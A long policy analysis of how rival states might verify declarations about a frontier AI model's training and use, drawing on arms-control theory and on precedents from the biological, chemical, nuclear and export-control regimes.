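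A state could therefore report a true score and still mislead its rival about what the model would do with a government's resources. AISI recommends reporting how performance changes as the budget grows, which would be much more informative than a single number. A larger budget helps more in some subjects than in others. On a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI expects the largest gains on tasks where a model can check its own work. These include writing code and breaking into computers, which are among the abilities that rival states fear most.

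### How training thresholds erode

Extra computation after training also weakens any threshold based on training computation. In an illustration from *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), an ability that would take 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length or makes repeated attempts. The developer would have cut training, the visible part of the computation, by 99 per cent and made up the difference at inference. The European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ and a revoked American one of 10²⁶ both leave out inference. Ansari would keep such thresholds, but only as a first screen for models that deserve attention.

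Training is also becoming more efficient. The draft agreement uses a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. Suppose a rival fears an ability that now takes 100,000 H100s to train. At that rate, the same job would take about 10,000 chips in a little over two years, 1,000 in a little over four and 100 in a little over six. The drafters consider 100,000 chips hard to hide and 10,000 still relatively easy to find. They are unsure about 1,000, and think finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

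Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Under the draft, officials could lower the thresholds immediately for thirty days, and governments would restrict the research that makes training more efficient, but a voluntary exchange of information would have neither protection.

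Developers can also avoid large runs through distillation and fine-tuning. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one and can reach comparable abilities with much less computation. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the operations used in the original training. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, that would fall within the draft's limit on further training. An army could adapt a commercial model to its needs without a run large enough to attract much notice.

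How much a rival can learn from large training runs depends on what it fears. A government that worries about falling behind can still learn a lot from them, because the newest models have so far needed them. A government that worries about a fixed ability, such as finding launchers, will learn less from them each year. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly conclude that as the computation needed for a violation shrinks, it becomes impractical for inspectors to find hidden chips before it becomes impractical to monitor known ones.

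The best fix is probably for states to declare all their large stocks of chips, whatever the chips are used for, and to give notice of training runs as a supplement. A state's total computing power limits how long its models can reason and how many copies it can run, so declaring it would remain useful even if training came to need much less of it. But most of those chips would normally be serving customers. A rival that planned against the whole stock would be treating chips that run commercial services, such as bank chatbots, as a potential military threat, and use-based transparency is supposed to relieve that fear.

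### Which model ran where

Under either position, if states test each other's models, each must know that the other hasn't handed over a weaker copy. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest running the test inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that would run only code both sides had approved and keep each side's secrets from the other. It could also help show that the tested model was the one in service. They warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. Hickey expects it to be particularly hard to confirm which model a weapon uses.

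A register of chips leaves a similar gap. An inspector may confirm that 20,000 chips are at the declared address without learning whether they are training a secret successor to Tern or answering questions from supermarkets. The draft agreement would therefore add cameras, measurements of power use and network traffic, and reruns of declared work to see whether the results match. Baker and colleagues have proposed several layers of such checks.

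Tern's table of users depends on the same evidence. The claim that the defence ministry runs one copy at one site means little unless someone can verify that the copy is Tern and that no other site has one. With that evidence, a government worried about capability would know which model to test and how much computing power was available to run it, but a government worried about use would still need to find out who had been using the model and for what purpose.

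## The case that neither kind of disclosure will reassure

Drawing on arms control theory, sceptics think that checking a declaration creates a new danger for the state that made it. A rival has little reason to believe Tern's table of users, or its test scores, unless it can check them. But the access it would need could also reveal the declaring state's weaknesses.

Rival states seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though the world's armed forces cost about $2.7 trillion in 2016. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is because inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears secret cheating, incomplete because an honest state could dispel that fear by letting its rival inspect.

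### A floor and a ceiling for openness

In the model, one state might secretly arm while another watches it. Let τ be the chance, in any one period, that the watching state detects an attempt to arm. An agreement deters secret cheating if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that one period's effort produces the new weapon, and k is the cost of that effort. G is how much better off the cheat would be with the weapon than after being caught. S is the largest reward the watching state could offer for compliance, which equals what the two sides together save by avoiding an arms race or war. The factor δ, slightly below 1, discounts what happens next period. The left side is the cheat's expected loss, since the reward disappears if the watching state detects the effort or the weapon appears. The right side is the cheat's expected gain.

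The smallest τ that satisfies this inequality is a floor, below which the watching state cannot count on compliance. There is also a ceiling, because with more openness the watching state learns more that would help it in a war or an arms race. The ceiling is the highest τ at which the agreement is worth at least as much to the two sides together as their best ways of openly breaking it. The watching state's best way is to attack or arm using what it has learned, and the other state's is to shut the inspectors out and then arm. If spies and satellites cannot provide the minimum openness by themselves, an agreement is possible if and only if the floor is no higher than the ceiling.

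Suppose a state needs a 60 per cent chance of detecting cheating, but its rival can safely allow only 40 per cent. The two will not agree. If a new, less revealing method of inspection lets the rival safely allow 70 per cent, both can accept any level between 60 and 70 per cent.

According to the model, if inspectors learned only whether a state was complying, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Neither side would have to trust the other, and the monitoring would not have to be perfect. So a sceptic who accepts the model needs to believe only that inspectors would learn too much, not that Beijing or Washington has bad intentions.

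A rival needs more disclosure to be reassured when a state can arm quickly, when the result would shift the balance of power a lot, and when the weapon resembles something civilian. All three conditions apply to frontier models. A state can safely disclose less when other secrets lie close to what inspectors examine. A closed state can also safely disclose less than one whose newspapers and private companies already reveal a good deal, so Beijing would probably find a given inspection more dangerous than Washington would.

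### Battleships, palaces and missile factories

The naval treaty of 1922 did not need inspectors because battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, and spies could count them. Aircraft were harder to limit, since a factory making civilian planes could soon make bombers. Inspections could have dealt with this, as Allied supervisors had shown in defeated Germany, but Britain refused them. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". If France saw how little Britain had in stock, it would doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

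In Iraq, United Nations inspectors needed to search Saddam Hussein's palaces and question staff of the office that had hidden his weapons programmes. That office also ran his personal security, the United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Saddam obstructed the inspectors, and senior American officials took this as a sign of guilt. After the invasion of 2003, investigators found that he had suspended the programmes by 1996. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the war would not have happened without this trade-off between allowing inspections and protecting his security, though this is hard to prove. But the case shows that a state may turn inspectors away even when it has no banned weapons to hide.

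The best precedent for agreement is the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. Washington first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them itself. The negotiators settled for much less access to missile factories, and the Americans devised a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving a factory was banned without revealing the design of permitted missiles. Hickey takes this treaty as a model for making civilian and military AI easier to tell apart. Coe and Vaynman's account suggests a different lesson, that inspections should be designed to collect less information.

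The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, though that figure does not measure how much of the spending an agreement would have saved.

### Which technologies states manage to control

Vaynman's later paper with Volpe, *Dual Use Deception*, examines for which technologies a state would have to show a rival more than it safely can. It sorts technologies by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily a rival can tell military uses from civilian ones, judged by a technology's physical features, how states develop it, where they deploy it and how fast they can convert it. If distinguishability is poor, the rival has to look more closely. Integration is how widely armies and economies use the technology. High integration reduces how much a state can safely show, because inspectors who come to look at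 one thing see many others.

| | Outsiders can tell military from civilian use | Outsiders cannot easily tell |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range missiles after 1970. Armies put them in silos, while space rockets stayed on open launch pads. States reached agreements with a mix of checks. | Nuclear technology. The same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb, but inspectors there learn little about the rest of the army. States accepted intrusive inspections. |
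| **Many uses** | Warships. Guns and armour give them away, but shipyards hold other secrets. States relied on their own spies. | Spacecraft after 1970. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed three times. |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner of the table the "dead zone". They placed 24 technologies in the table, some twice because their properties changed, for a total of 29 episodes. By their own grading, 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. But only five episodes fall in the dead zone. One is motor vehicles, which governments probably had little wish to limit anyway. Another is modern biotechnology, where states reached a treaty with no means of verification.

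The anti-satellite talks are the clearest case. The Soviet Union wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The United States insisted that the Shuttle was civilian but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check this. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify, and that inspecting space systems could create an "unacceptable risk" by disclosing information about them.

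Missiles are a more hopeful case. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze, partly because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme. By the early 1970s its missiles and space rockets looked different, and the Americans stopped demanding inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit the later success to better spy satellites, whereas Vaynman and Volpe emphasise the change in the rockets. Both probably helped. For AI, the first explanation would suggest improving intelligence, and the second would suggest building military systems that look different from civilian ones.

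### Why AI falls in the dead zone

AI is not among the 24 technologies. Vaynman and Volpe counted only weapons and the vehicles that carry them, leaving out technologies that support or improve weapons, such as communications. Their view of AI is therefore an untested prediction from their theory. They expect the signs of military use to lie deep inside each AI system, so a rival would need access to its inner workings to find them. They also expect governments to refuse that access, because armies and companies will use AI for so much else. CISAC's *Dual Use Deception* (2024), a notice for a talk by the two at Stanford, explicitly places foundation models in the dead zone.

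Tern fits the description, and its code would help an inspector even less than the forecast assumes, because a bank and the defence ministry use the same code and differ only in their requests. While an inspector at a uranium plant learns about uranium, one who read the ministry's requests to Tern would learn which vehicles had broken down, which foreign documents officers wanted translated, and anything else they had typed.

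Some sceptics go further and reject the comparison with weapons altogether. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, says that treating AI as something inspectors can count and cap is a category error, because the contest is over industrial inputs such as computing power, chip factories and talent. This objection is stronger against a register of chips than against a declaration of use, which caps nothing. But if the contest is industrial, learning that Tern mostly serves businesses may not reassure a rival much, since a more productive economy is part of what the rival fears.

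One possible way out of the dead zone is to govern the weapons that use the model rather than the model itself, as the CISAC notice suggests. This is consistent with Hickey, who rates military hardware as highly distinguishable. The approach could work for warships and large missiles, but Vaynman and Volpe put drones since 2006 in the dead zone too, and it would not cover an army's use of AI for office work.

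In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe also propose making military AI recognisable. An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would require military systems to have distinct hardware, verifiable watermarks or particular safety protocols. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to markets. The defence ministry's copy of Tern would then be easy to recognise, but an army planning a surprise could use an unmarked civilian copy, so a rival would still want to check the civilian copies.

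They also suggest that states regulate behaviour and watch for its effects. A state doesn't need to inspect any model to see that a rival has attacked a power grid. But it sees this only after the damage is done, and a declaration of use is supposed to reassure beforehand.

### Daley's feedback loop

In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspectors would have to visit because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Each number reflected a government's judgement of how much doubt it could accept, not a scientific finding. The treaty the two sides signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors.

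*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on this episode to warn people who design AI agreements. Its reference case is an American-Chinese agreement to declare every training run above a certain size in advance and to carry out such runs only under monitoring. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep tamper-evident records. A joint secretariat would compare these with lists of chips and ask for access if something looked wrong. Daley assumes that both governments want to avoid surprises. A government that expected a small lead to become permanent would have no reason to join.

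Even with that assumption, he expects each state's fears to make the other's worse. The state that keeps the records fears what its rival could infer from them, so it hands over less. The rival is then less certain that the records are truthful. Opponents of the agreement in the rival's capital use that uncertainty to demand stronger proof. Stronger proof requires more access, which makes the first state more afraid of spying.

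Better technology may not help. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, argues that the same improvement can serve both monitoring and spying. An AI system that detects a secret training run from patterns of chip use might also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power. The rival can also keep the data and analyse it again in five years with a much better model.

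Daley's case is about training. Usage records would probably drive the loop faster, because they describe what people are doing and when. For Tern, they might reveal the following.

| Record | What it would help to confirm | What else a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Names of business customers | That the 40,000 businesses exist | Which arms makers and power companies depend on Tern, and so whom an attack on its data centres would hurt |
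| Computing time by site and hour | That the defence ministry stays near 4 per cent | When military staff are working through the night, perhaps before an operation |
| Categories of request | That the ministry only translates and orders parts | Which languages have become urgent, and which equipment keeps failing |
| Full text of requests and answers | That nobody is choosing targets | Nearly everything the staff are working on |

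Disclosing use can fail to reassure a rival even if nobody lies about Tern. Suppose the declaring state offers only yearly totals. Its rival objects that a yearly figure would not reveal a few weeks of planning strikes, and asks for daily figures. These show a jump in the defence ministry's use whenever the fleet prepares to sail. One of the declaring state's admirals notices that the rival could use this as a warning, and has the figures rounded. A critic of the agreement in the rival's parliament then asks what the rounding is meant to hide, and demands to see the requests themselves.

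### Separating the answer from the secrets

Daley's main remedy is "filterability". A monitoring system should use technical means and institutional rules to separate information about compliance from everything else, and let the inspected state verify what the system collected, kept and passed on. He builds on Vaynman's idea of demonstrable control over information. The sensor at the missile factory is a good example, because it gave inspectors information about one type of missile without revealing the rest.

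It had an easier task, though, because a sensor can measure a missile's physical features, while a person or program has to interpret a request to Tern to decide whether the request helped choose a target. Cryptographers are working on ways to answer questions about records without opening them. Even if they succeed, the two governments will still have to agree on what to ask. Daley considers filtering unproven against a hostile state, even for training runs.

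He would also have experts test how much a system leaks, including when a rival asks the same question many times or combines the answers with other information. A single answer of "yes, below 5 per cent" reveals little about the defence ministry, but a year of hourly answers could reveal its pattern of work, which a rival could then explain using satellite pictures of the fleet. Daley cites research that measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow tasks, a useful start but far from a test of a whole monitoring system. No agreement can control what other information spies combine with the answers.

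A third party could do the filtering, as with Brundage's neutral auditor. Coe and Vaynman agree that this would remove the trade-off in principle, if both states trusted the monitor to report cheating and keep everything else secret. After the weapons inspections in Iraq, a government would have good reason to ask whether inspectors were also working for another state.

The nuclear record is more encouraging. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) points out that nearly all states disclosed their nuclear energy sites to international inspectors. Washington and Moscow also told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were and admitted inspectors close to sensitive missiles and warheads. The paper argues that, with enough preparation, secrecy about AI chips could become manageable too. This argument is persuasive for the location of a data centre but weaker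 for records of use, because nuclear inspectors could do their work without seeing much of the economy or the rest of the military.

### How much doubt is tolerable

No amount of filtering will remove all doubt, so governments have to decide how much doubt they will accept. During the Cold War, opponents of a full nuclear test ban pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by testing in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but nobody knew how practical it was. Opponents assumed it would be easy and rejected any remaining risk, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the consequences of being caught. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of these disputes, expects the same argument over AI. Whoever can present each imaginable way to cheat as proof that the agreement is worthless will have the advantage.

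The Aerospace Corporation (2024) notes that the 2020 US National Space Policy calls for arms control that is "effectively verifiable", a lower standard than foolproof. To apply this standard to Tern, the two governments would have to set figures for how much undeclared military use a rival must be able to detect, how soon, and with what probability. They might, for instance, tolerate undeclared military use below 1 per cent of Tern's computing time for a month.

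Daley proposes that experts test the claims about cheating before negotiators take fixed positions. The experts would agree beforehand on which threats to study, disclose who paid for the work, repeat one another's tests and publish ranges of uncertainty. A panel that both sides trusted could handle the secret parts. One precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, whose methods became part of the verification system for the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. That group took two decades, too long for AI, so Daley suggests short rounds that could start unofficially. He expects these measures to slow the loop but not stop it.

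A declaration of use may also need less proof than an arms control treaty. Coe and Vaynman observe that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons requires less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons would matter less. By the same reasoning, a rival that has given up nothing in exchange for Tern's declaration loses less if the declaration is false. It can keep its forces and treat the declaration as one piece of evidence among several, but a rival that stays fully armed has not been reassured very much.

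The sceptics' argument is weakest where the stakes would make both sides prefer restraint. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence, AI powerful enough to overwhelm other states' armed forces, is so dangerous that each side would rather hold back if it believed the other would too. It also argues that such a large project would be hard to hide. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, states would be less tempted to cheat, and spies could do more of the checking. But this supports an agreement about a few enormous projects, from which a rival would learn nothing about who uses Tern.

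Refusing to disclose also has drawbacks. Before the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* warned that losing the treaty's limits and information exchanges would increase mistrust and lead both sides to plan for the worst. AI rivals already plan for the worst, so even a partial declaration might be an improvement.

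A partial declaration could resemble the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Inspectors watched reactors and centrifuge plants closely but did not monitor the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman think an agreement that covered those bases might have been impossible. Under a similar agreement, Tern would open its commercial data centres and health ministry to an auditor but keep its defence ministry's records closed. The rival could then check most of the computing time, but not the 4 per cent that worries it most.

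## How declarations of peaceful purpose worked for other dual-use technologies

For decades, governments have declared to one another that their laboratories, chemical plants, reactors and imported machinery serve peaceful purposes. Some of those declarations were false, and whether anyone found out depended mostly on what outsiders could count, which equipment they could recognise and which buildings they could enter.

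### Biology: annual returns without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans making or keeping biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification, but it does not ban any particular microbe. An army may grow a little anthrax to test a vaccine, but not enough to fill bombs. The treaty set up no inspectorate to check which one an army was doing.

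In 1986 the members agreed to exchange annual returns. According to CBW Events, which reports on the treaty's meetings, the aim was to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". Each return covers the previous calendar year and is due by 15 April, as the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *How to submit* explains. The members expanded the forms in 1991, and a state with a biological defence programme now reports:

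- the programme's aims and funding, including work by contractors
- the location of each main site, and the floor area of its laboratories at each level of containment
- the number of military and civilian staff, and their scientific fields
- the microbes and toxins they study, and any outdoor experiments with airborne germs
- their policy on publishing results, with a list of recent papers

This is much more than the single line Tern's defence ministry gets. Other forms cover vaccine factories, unusual disease outbreaks and any past weapons programme since 1946.

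For years most members of the Biological Weapons Convention did not file confidence-building returns. The number of returns has risen steadily for about a decade, and by the early 2020s about half the members filed one. The public can read a return only if the state that filed it agrees, according to *CBM statistics* (2024). *BWC confidence-building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, also reports doubts about whether the returns are complete and accurate, and says they receive little analysis. CBW Events suggests that some states may not bother to file because nobody has made clear what the returns achieve. The members last changed the forms in 2011, and a speaker at a United Nations session in August 2025 described those changes as very minor. Transparency was still on the agenda in August 2026, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

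The Soviet Union filed returns from the first year, 1987, while it ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of the work was done inside Biopreparat, nominally a civilian organisation that made medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax had escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain, and the West learned from him how large the programme was. Russia admitted in its 1992 return that an offensive programme had continued until that March, but American and British officials thought the account left a good deal out.

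Visits revealed more than the forms. In January 1991 American and British experts toured four Biopreparat institutes. They saw aerosol test chambers and containment halls that seemed much larger than vaccine research needed, but their hosts denied any weapons work and kept them out of some areas. That December a Soviet delegation toured American sites. One of its members, Biopreparat's deputy head Ken Alibek, concluded that the United States had no offensive programme, but by his account the delegation's official report claimed that it did.

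In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to open non-military sites to each other. Over the next two years the Americans and British visited more Russian plants, and the Russians visited sites including drug factories in the United States and Britain. The three never agreed on rules for visiting military laboratories, and the visits lapsed. A wider attempt to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention ended in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. It argued that inspections would not catch cheats and would expose defence and commercial secrets, much as sceptics now argue about AI.

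The visitors' best evidence was equipment that did not fit the declared purpose. Even that was open to dispute, because a fermenter can grow a vaccine or a weapon, and a laboratory can destroy its cultures before visitors arrive. Equipment is weaker evidence for AI. Tern needs the same chips to translate documents as to choose targets, so a tour of the defence ministry's data centre would reveal very little. The systems connected to Tern might reveal more, since the ministry would struggle to explain why ordering spare parts required a live feed from surveillance drones.

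### Chemistry: a purpose with a quantity attached

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the most exact test of purpose. It treats any toxic chemical, and any ingredient for making one, as a weapon unless two conditions hold:

1. The owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine, research or protection against chemical weapons.
2. The types and quantities are consistent with that purpose.

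Thiodiglycol is used to make ink and can also be turned into mustard gas. A company that needs five tonnes a year for ink but holds fifty would have to explain the excess. The same test, whether a chemical is held for a peaceful purpose, also applies to chemicals that appear on no control list. Chlorine is legal in a waterworks, but it became a chemical weapon when Syrian forces dropped cylinders of it on towns.

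An intention is hard to inspect, so the treaty attaches declarations and inspections to quantities. The main thresholds are as follows.

| Chemicals | Example | Civilian use | Declaration required above | Inspection possible above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | Almost none outside research | 100 grams a year at one laboratory. No country may hold more than 1 tonne in total. | Any declared site |
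| Schedule 2 (most ingredients) | Thiodiglycol | Inks and dyes | 1 tonne a year | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | Plastics | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Many industrial products | Very wide | 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors enforce the Chemical Weapons Convention, collects declarations of what states plan as well as what they have done. Its *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) also covers the activities states expected in 2026 at sites with listed chemicals. If a plant adds Schedule 2 or 3 work later in the year, its government must report it at least five days before the work begins. This rule is a precedent for the advance notice in Tern's declaration, though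 its notice period is much shorter than Tern's ninety days.

Each member state has a national authority that collects companies' figures and reports them to The Hague. Britain's is part of the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, whose *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* describes how the authority handles declarations, inspections and licences. An AI developer could likewise report to a domestic body, which would pass on only what the two governments had agreed to exchange.

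The OPCW used to plan 241 industrial inspections a year. It cut back during the pandemic and planned 200 for each of 2024 and 2025, including 130 at plants in the table's last row. About 5,000 sites are open to inspection, so the average is about one visit per site every 25 years, although inspectors visit sites with the most dangerous chemicals much more often.

Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention compare a plant's reactors, pipes, stocks and shipping records with its declared production, and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. They can also take samples, and the company may ask them to run the analyser in a "blinded" mode, which reports only chemicals relevant to the treaty. This is very close to what Daley means by filterability, and it has worked inside commercial factories. It depends on a library of chemical signatures to search for, and nobody has a similar library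 of AI requests that amount to choosing a target.

Routine inspections cover declared plants. The treaty also lets a member demand a "challenge inspection" at short notice of any site in another member's territory, declared or not, but no member did so in the treaty's first 25 years. Members apparently thought that accusing another government so publicly would do too much diplomatic harm, or was too likely to produce nothing.

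Syria is the clearest failure. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals for destruction. Within about two years, inspectors found traces of undeclared ingredients for nerve agents at a military research site. In April 2017 sarin killed dozens more people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and international investigators blamed the government. Inspectors could not search properly until Bashar al-Assad fell. Syria had declared 26 sites, but more than 100 others may have been involved, according to Global Issues' *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction* (2026). In less than a year from March 2025, teams visited 19 locations, only four of which Syria had declared.

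Comparing quantity with declared purpose could also work for AI. As an invented example, suppose Tern processes a trillion tokens a day and computing time is roughly proportional to tokens. The defence ministry's 4 per cent of computing time would then be about 40 billion tokens. If the ministry translates 20,000 pages a day at 2,000 tokens a page, translation takes 40 million tokens, a thousandth of the ministry's use. Ordering spare parts could hardly explain the rest. A rival would know that the declared purposes did not account for the ministry's use, though not what else the ministry was doing.

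But the test would be much looser than it is for chemicals. A given amount of ink needs a predictable amount of thiodiglycol, whereas the number of tokens depends on how long the user lets the model reason. The ministry could explain a high token count by saying that it wants very careful translations. The test would also miss a small misuse.

### Nuclear energy: every gram in place, and a secret programme next door

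Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise to keep their nuclear material in peaceful use and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check. Inspectors work rather like auditors. For each plant and period they calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 120, ships 100 and ends with 519, 1 kilogram is unaccounted for. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb, so this check is sensitive at a small plant. At a plant that handles 8 tonnes a year, a measurement error of 1 per cent is 80 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also rely on seals and cameras.

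Iraq passed this test through the 1980s, when inspectors visited its main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year and found the declared material where it should have been. In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. Within months they discovered a large programme to enrich uranium and design a bomb. Part of it had been at Tuwaitha, in buildings that inspectors previously had no routine right to enter. One enrichment method used giant electromagnets. The United States had abandoned this method as inefficient after the Second World War, so few people had been looking for it. When inspectors photographed lorries removing the equipment that June, Iraqi guards fired into the air.

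In the 1980s, inspectors confirmed that Iraq's declaration was correct but not that it was complete, and in practice they did little to check for anything Iraq had left out. The equivalent for Tern would be confirming every row of the table while an undeclared second model ran in the next building.

North Korea soon gave a more encouraging example, in which physical evidence exposed a false declaration. In 1992 it declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on a single occasion. IAEA scientists analysed samples from the site and concluded that it had separated plutonium several times. They could tell because the mixture of isotopes changes with the plutonium's age and with the fuel's time in the reactor. The agency then asked to inspect two undeclared waste sites, but North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty.

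The IAEA responded to both cases with the Additional Protocol, a further agreement whose model text its board approved in 1997. A state that accepts it also declares uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, research that involves no nuclear material, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit many of these places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already at the site. They can also wipe surfaces to collect microscopic particles that show whether anyone has enriched uranium there.

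Joining the Additional Protocol is voluntary. By 30 June 2025, safeguards agreements were in force for 191 states and Additional Protocols for 144 of them, according to the IAEA. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* reports that 47 states had a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol at the end of 2024.

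Even where inspectors have these powers, completeness takes much longer to establish than accuracy. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 137 states that had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol. It concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them. For another 61, it could reach that conclusion only for the declared material, because it was still evaluating whether there was any other. An outside body would probably need more than a few months to certify to a rival that Tern's declaration is complete.

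The Additional Protocol's broader declaration requirements have a fairly good counterpart in AI. Declaring centrifuge factories helps because a secret enrichment plant needs centrifuges. Similarly, a secret data centre needs chips, which come from very few manufacturers. A full account of computing time would serve the same purpose as the inspectors' accounts of nuclear material.

Frontier AI has no counterpart to the physical evidence used to check declarations about nuclear technology. Instruments can distinguish reactor fuel from bomb material, and uranium enriched to 90 per cent is strong evidence against a claim that it is for an ordinary power station. An hour of computing has no comparable grade that would indicate its purpose. A deleted model also leaves no physical residue like the uranium dust that can remain on a facility's walls.

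The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons, including the United States and China, and those five have opened only selected civilian plants to inspectors. The two countries would be asking each other to accept oversight of AI that neither has ever accepted for its whole nuclear industry.

### Exports: asking the buyer

In export control, the buyer declares the purpose. An end-user certificate is a signed statement of who will use a product and for what, usually with a promise not to pass the product on. For some sales, the buyer's government must also provide a statement. According to the International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide*, an American company seeking a licence to sell controlled goods worth more than $50,000 to China generally needs one from China's commerce ministry.

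Officials then test some of these statements by visiting the buyer. The main American agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), completed 1,840 such end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. All but 54 took place after the goods had shipped. An officer looks for the product, asks how it is being used and recommends one of three ratings. "Favourable" means the buyer is following the rules. "Unfavourable" means there are signs of a violation, such as goods that have gone to somebody else. "Unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the buyer would not cooperate or could not be found.

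The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) gives the ratings for 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023.

| Rating | Checks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 544 | 80% |
| Unfavourable | 38 | 6% |
| Unverified | 94 | 14% |

Other figures are similar. BIS told Congress that it had rated about 75 per cent of some 1,151 checks favourable, according to the journalist David Shepardson. The State Department, which runs its own checks on arms exports, found 27 per cent of the cases it closed in fiscal year 2025 unfavourable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*. The most common reason was refusal to cooperate, in 55 cases. BIS would normally class such cases as unverified.

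These shares do not measure how often buyers in general lie, because officials pick the shipments that look risky. But in the Russian cases, officers were more than twice as likely to come away without an answer as to find signs of a violation, and people checking AI declarations should probably expect something similar. The two governments would need to agree in advance what a rival may conclude when it asks about Tern's defence ministry and gets no answer.

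China has tightly limited these visits. In 2004 the two countries agreed on procedures for them, settling years of American complaints about poor cooperation, according to FreightWaves' *China to ease stance on U.S. export end-use checks*. But a House committee later complained that officials can check goods in China only within a restricted time after shipment, compared with up to five years elsewhere, according to McClafferty and Mince (2023), in *House 90-Day Review Report*. By October 2022, China had allowed no checks for more than two years.

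BIS then began to punish delay. A foreign government now has 60 days to let a check go ahead, after which BIS may put the buyer on its Unverified List. After another 60 days, BIS may move the buyer to the Entity List, which makes American goods much harder to get. Axelrod (2023), who led export enforcement at the time, told Congress that officers completed more than 130 checks in China in the following year. China cooperated because refusal now threatened its companies' access to American goods, not because it had become more trusting. A rival that only receives Tern's declaration can't apply similar pressure unless the two governments attach a benefit to the declaration.

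Even with access, officials checked few exports. *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), from the same inspector general, lists 642 post-shipment checks for China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, against about 9.35 million exports. That is roughly one check for every 14,600 exports, though most of those exports were presumably harmless. The yearly number of checks rose from 62 in 2022 to 238 in 2023, then fell to 174. Officials never carried out 23 of the 642. Another 76 stayed open past their deadlines, half of them for more than a year, and BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. In 13 cases, BIS failed to put buyers with bad results on its watch list.

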